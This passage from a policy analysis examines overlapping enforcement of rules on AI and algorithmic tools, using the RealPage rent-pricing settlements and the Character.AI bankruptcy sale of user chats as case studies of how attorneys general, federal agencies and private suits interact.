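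The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication with an argument from engineering in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). If a car has two separate braking circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. A third circuit cuts that to one in a thousand, so a car with mediocre parts can still stop reliably. Landau saw similar protection in the United States Constitution, with its separate branches and its states. The argument depends on the circuits failing independently. If they all draw fluid from one reservoir, a single leak disables them together.

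The legal scholar William Buzbee was more pessimistic in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). He argued that regulators neglect shared problems much as herders may ruin a pasture that none of them owns. The first regulator to act pays for the investigation and lawsuits while the others also benefit, and voters cannot tell whom to blame when nothing happens. His examples included urban sprawl and climate change.

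In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that federal agencies with overlapping powers should usually coordinate to keep the benefits of overlap and reduce its drawbacks, because merging agencies is difficult and can destroy expertise. Agencies can consult one another, sign written agreements or make rules jointly, and the President can push them to do so. State AGs have no equivalent of the President above them, so their coordination is voluntary.

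### How much three enforcers can catch

If three offices each independently catch 10 percent of violations, each misses 90 percent. All three miss 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so together they catch about 27 percent. Ten such offices would catch about 65 percent.

Now suppose that all three offices rely on the same complaints. Only 20 percent of violations lead to a complaint, and each office independently catches half of those. Each office alone catches 10 percent of all violations, and together they catch 17.5 percent (0.2 × (1 − 0.5³)). Adding more offices can't raise the total above 20 percent, because no office looks at violations that don't lead to a complaint.

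Buzbee's problem can make three enforcers less effective than one. If each expects the others to act and its catch rate falls to 3 percent, together they catch less than 9 percent, while a single diligent office would have caught 10. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security if each one relaxes because the others are there.

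Nobody knows what share of AI tools' violations enforcers catch, but the arithmetic suggests that an extra enforcer helps most when it uses a different method to find them. An insurance department that reads rate filings, or a nonprofit that sends testers to a chatbot, can find violations that nobody has complained about. A second agency that relies on complaints adds less, especially if some complaints never reach it, as the state Comptroller's auditors found in New York City.

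### RealPage and the rent-pricing cases

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents. The states suing it allege that landlords gave the software confidential data about their own apartments, knowing it would use the data to recommend prices to their competitors too. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Secures $7 Million Multistate Settlement With Property Management Company Livcor* (2026) describes the claim that the software helped landlords keep rents high even when they had many empty apartments and would normally have cut them.

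ProPublica reported on RealPage's rent-pricing software in October 2022, and renters started suing almost immediately. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, counts about 50 large apartment owners and operators among the defendants in those class actions. The District of Columbia's attorney general sued in November 2023, and the Justice Department and a group of states followed in August 2024. Every attorney general could have looked at the software earlier, but the public lawsuits all came after one news story, so the fifty potential enforcers had not been detecting problems independently.

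They did obtain different remedies:

| Who sued | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Renters | $359.9 million from class settlements, plus promises to change business practices |
| Justice Department | RealPage must change its software; no payment |
| Coalition of nine states | $7 million from Greystar and $7 million from LivCor, both landlords |
| District of Columbia | $1.4 million from two landlords, then $9.3 million from two more |
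| Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington | Still able to seek fines and court orders after a July 2026 ruling |

In its November 2025 settlement with the Justice Department, RealPage agreed to accept a monitor and stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, but paid no fine. The company then argued that the settlement made the states' antitrust claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. The states asked a federal court in North Carolina to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

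The states have a good practical reason to continue, because only the Justice Department can ask the court to enforce its settlement, and a later administration might choose not to. If the court accepted RealPage's argument, any company facing several governments could settle with the most lenient one and use that settlement against the rest. No court appears to have ruled on the argument yet.

The states' settlement with LivCor, announced on 18 June 2026, shows what they wanted beyond the federal deal. LivCor must stop using any software that recommends rents from competitors' confidential prices, and must stop sharing its own confidential prices with rivals. If it uses another company's pricing program that lacks the certification set out in the settlement, it must accept a court-appointed monitor. It must also help the states in their case against RealPage and the remaining landlords.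 Each landlord's cooperation helps the states pursue the next, because a landlord that used the software can explain how it worked.

The state of Massachusetts received only $649,842 for two buildings with about 1,541 apartments, or roughly $420 per apartment. As of June, the settlement still needed a federal court's approval, and RealPage and the landlords Camden, Pinnacle and Willow Bridge were still fighting the suit.

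The District of Columbia reached its own settlements. Two landlords agreed to pay $1.4 million and change how they set prices (Brown 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*). Two more later settled for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). Together with the Greystar and LivCor payments, these settlements total $24.7 million, about 7 percent of the renters' settlement fund.

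Most of the compensation therefore came from private lawsuits. The official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, describes the class as everyone who paid rent at a property licensed to use the software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. The companies deny wrongdoing.

The fund is less generous per person than it sounds. The six landlords in the government case operate about 1.3 million apartments. If the class covered only those apartments, the fund would average about $277 for each, before lawyers' fees, or a little over $3 for each month of the class period. The real class is probably larger, because many other landlords faced the private suits, which would lower the average. But only renters who file a claim will be paid, which raises the amount each of them receives.

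### What the private deals took from the states

Five attorneys general, from Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia, also had claims against RealPage and landlords. In July 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee, where the renters' class actions were pending, ruled that the private settlements barred them from seeking money on behalf of their residents, but that they could still seek civil fines and injunctions, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

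A class settlement can bar a state from recovering the same money for consumers while leaving it free to seek a fine. Suppose a landlord overcharged a renter by $50 a month for two years, or $1,200 in total. She receives $150 from the class settlement and, in return, gives up her claim to the rest. If her state's AG could then sue for the same $1,200 on her behalf, the landlord would have to pay for a claim it had already settled. Her settlement doesn't affect the state's claim to a fine, because that claim never belonged to her.

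The rule prevents strict duplication, and without it companies would have much less reason to settle with anyone. But it also lets private lawyers decide how much a claim settles for, even when an AG might have pressed it harder. If an AG thinks renters deserved $600 each and the settlement gave them less, the AG cannot win them the difference. The state can collect a fine, but it doesn't have to share the money with renters.

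The AGs tried to influence the settlement amount. Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reports that the judge rejected their renewed request to take part in the negotiations but said he would consider their objections. A 2005 federal law requires companies to notify state officials of a proposed class settlement at least 90 days before a judge can give final approval, but by then the two sides have already agreed on a figure, and it is much harder to change. The court approved the renters' settlements in October.

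The defendants have had to fight the same allegations in several courts, which is a real drawback of overlapping enforcement. But the federal deal brought no money and the private deals could not produce fines, so one enforcer could hardly have replaced the others.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which Kentucky and Pennsylvania were already suing, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It planned to sell its assets, including its users' private conversations.

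A bankruptcy court tries to raise money for creditors. Users are usually not creditors, so normally nobody in the case speaks for them. On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice reserving the right to object to a sale of Character.AI users' private chats. The chats covered more than 21 million U.S. accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

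If a company's privacy policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders, the company generally cannot sell that data in bankruptcy until the court has appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on the risks to users. The judge must also consider whether the sale would break other laws. In one case, the company argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, while the states pointed to its promise that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

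The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, also asked for an ombudsman. On 30 October the judge, Brendan Shannon, encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered an appointment. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, credits the states' urging, though the Trustee's request probably helped. By 18 November the Trustee had appointed Lucy Thomson.

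Meanwhile the company had found an opening bidder for its app and user data. It chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC on 14 November, the day after the LLC was formed. The bidder offered $10 million and did not name its investors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that, under that first contract, the promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed.

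The coalition, by then 42 AGs, objected and asked the court to reject the bidder and its $350,000 "break-up fee", which the bidder would collect if the company sold to someone else. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. They also complained that the buyer could resell the data without telling users, the states or the court.

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Judge Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder only if it revealed who was behind it. The company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Giella reports that the U.S. Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the bidder, but the states kept pressing theirs.

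Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million, $24.7 million of it in cash. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million. The judge will hear arguments on both sales on 7 and 8 December, so he has not yet decided whether to approve them. As of 5 December, the coalition had won some of what it sought:

| What the states wanted | Where it stood |
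|---|---|
| A privacy ombudsman | The court ordered it |
| The name of the opening bidder's backer | The judge required it |
| A different opening bidder | The judge refused, and the same bidder won the auction |
| No transfer of children's chats | The sale excludes accounts of users under 18 |
| No transfer of other sensitive chats | Adult users' chat histories go to the buyer |
| No transfer of models trained on sensitive data | The buyer gets the AI models |
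| Binding privacy duties for the buyer | The buyer has promised high standards; the judge could still impose terms |

Excluding children's accounts is the most valuable result for users, although the company may have agreed to it partly to avoid a longer court fight. The exclusion may miss many children. A 14-year-old who entered a false birth date may count as an adult, and so may someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* does not explain how the company will identify these users.

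Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that a model trained on children's conversations can retain traces of them after the company deletes the originals. The states cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. In 2022, for example, the commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built on data from children using its Kurbo programme. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models.

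At the company's stated losses, a three-month pause would cost $24 million to $27 million, about as much as the winning bid's cash payment. The company could run out of money before anyone finished the review, and the data would still need an owner. The judge could instead approve the sale with conditions, such as a duty to honour deletion requests. The company reportedly has records of where its training data came from, so the ombudsman could start with those.

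The bankruptcy paused most private suits, but neither Kentucky's case nor Pennsylvania's appears to have ended. Public enforcement is most useful as backup here, because families who had not already settled would have to wait. But if Kentucky wins a penalty, it would have to claim the money in the bankruptcy, and in a liquidation fines generally rank behind ordinary debts.

### Where the gaps are

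Some gaps come from statutes and would remain however hard officials worked. Others exist even though somebody has the power to act.

| Gap | Evidence | Who could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt industries | In 2018, 21 states' consumer laws exempted insurers and 14 exempted utilities | Insurance departments and utility regulators; often nobody at state level for employers' own health plans |
| No right to sue | Applicants cannot sue over a missing notice under Colorado's or New York City's law | One public office in each place |
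| Too little technical skill | The head of New York City's consumer department said that her staff were not experts in AI | The city's technology office, if the department asks |
| Promises that expire | Harbor Group's duty to report voucher denials has ended | Testers, or a renter who complains |

An exemption does little harm if another regulator covers the industry, as insurance departments do for insurers. Employer health plans that federal law bars insurance departments from regulating are a gap in state protection, because other state enforcers can also do little about how those plans decide claims.

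The lack of private rights to sue is more serious because it leaves a single public office as the only enforcer. Colorado's new law on automated decisions is the clearest example, since it lacks the backup that Landau's reasoning calls for. The federal court order in xAI's lawsuit will stop the state's attorney general from acting on violations in the law's first weeks or months. If rejected applicants could sue over a missing explanation, or if district attorneys could bring cases, someone could still enforce the rule despite the order.

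Tenant screening fits Buzbee's theory better. Attorneys general and state civil rights agencies could both investigate a scoring company, but they mostly pursued landlords and left renters and nonprofits to challenge the scoring companies.

Settlements can leave gaps later, when their terms expire. Earnest's reporting duty and the limits on SafeRent's scores should both expire by spring 2030, and officials and renters will then have to find the evidence themselves. A public calendar of expiry dates would cost very little, and another agency could use it to decide when to test a company again.

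### What overlap costs companies

Most of the evidence on costs comes from estimates made before the rules took effect. California's privacy agency estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $834 million in the first year of enforcement. In May 2025, after narrowing the rules, it lowered the estimate to $143 million, mostly because it expected the rules to no longer cover about 90 percent of the businesses originally included.

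Critics of state-by-state regulation often cite a 2022 forecast that state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. It came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wanted Congress to replace those laws. The forecast covers privacy law generally and depends on what states might do, so it is weak evidence about AI rules. There appears to be no comparable study of what companies have spent complying with several states' AI laws at once.

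Compliance costs vary a lot with the kind of rule. Where states ban the same practice to different degrees, a company can follow the strictest ban everywhere. A landlord who sets rents using only public data should satisfy the LivCor terms, the federal deal with RealPage and most city ordinances on rent-pricing software. Required procedures are harder to combine. New York City's annual bias audit does not satisfy Colorado's duty to explain a rejection, and neither replaces California's notice, so a company that hires in all three places pays for each.

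A company facing investigations in several states also has to answer similar questions repeatedly. Companies often prefer joint investigations because they reduce this repetition. LivCor made one deal with nine states. Negotiating nine separate deals would probably have cost it more in legal fees, and it might have ended up with nine slightly different sets of rules for the same software.

Direct conflicts are rare, and companies can usually work around them. Federal rules generally stop lenders from asking loan applicants about race, except for mortgages, but Massachusetts required Earnest to test its lending models for racial disparities. A lender can obey both by estimating race from names and addresses. New York City does not allow such estimates in its hiring audits, so a bank with an office there may have to use one method for borrowers and another for job applicants to comply with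 both rules.

Rules on keeping and deleting data conflict less than they appear to. A company may have to keep records of its automated decisions for years, while a person may ask it to delete her data. State privacy laws generally let the company refuse the request when another law requires it to keep the data.

The Character.AI sale raises a less familiar version of this problem, because the states wanted to keep children's chats from the buyer, but some of those chats may be evidence in Kentucky's lawsuit. If the old company deletes them as it winds down, Kentucky could lose proof of what characters told children. If it keeps them, someone has to pay to store them safely after the staff have gone. The court could protect both interests by giving the chats to a custodian who may release them only for litigation.

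The most serious potential conflict is with the federal government. If a court accepted the Justice Department's equal protection argument from the Colorado case, a New Jersey employer might break federal law by complying with the state's disparate-impact rules. No court has decided this yet.

### How states share the work

Multistate cases usually have a few lead offices that do most of the investigating and negotiating, while others contribute money, documents or a signature. The lead offices often sign agreements that let them share evidence without making it public. A state whose consumer division has only two or three people can join a case it could not have brought alone.

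The Character.AI cases show how one office's work can support another's. Several states, including Illinois, began investigating the company after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death in 2024, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office. Kentucky and Pennsylvania then sued under different laws. When the company went bankrupt, the coalition raised its concerns with the court within two days, drawing on Kentucky's complaint and attaching Pennsylvania's petition. The National Association of Attorneys General supplied bankruptcy counsel, as Bot Mutiny reports, so states don't each need a specialist in bankruptcy sales of chatbot companies, which few have.

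Membership in the coalition is voluntary and changes from one filing to the next. Florida, Maryland and Missouri joined the November objection, while Massachusetts signed the October notice but not the objection. Texas signed neither. Residents of states outside the coalition may still benefit from conditions it wins, because a court would probably apply them to the whole platform.

Overlapping enforcement also gives offices a reason to free-ride. Signing a joint letter takes little work and lets an AG announce that she has taken on the AI companies, while taking one to trial can occupy a team for years. In December 2025, 42 AGs wrote to chatbot companies, and by the following December fewer than half that number appear to have sued one. Some of the rest may be investigating in private, and it would be wasteful for all of them to sue. Still, the number of signatures on a letter is a poor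 guide to how many offices are willing to do the work of enforcement.

Other regulators work with offices that do the same job in different states. State insurance departments are testing a shared questionnaire through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In April 2025, California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of seven states formed a consortium to share expertise and coordinate investigations under their privacy laws.

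Coordination between different agencies in the same place is often weaker. New York City's consumer department, for example, does not have to tell the city's human rights commission when a published audit shows a low impact ratio. Freeman and Rossi's simplest tool, a short written agreement, would help. The department could promise to send the commission every published audit it reviews, along with any complaint that names the same employer, and the commission could report back on which ones it investigated.
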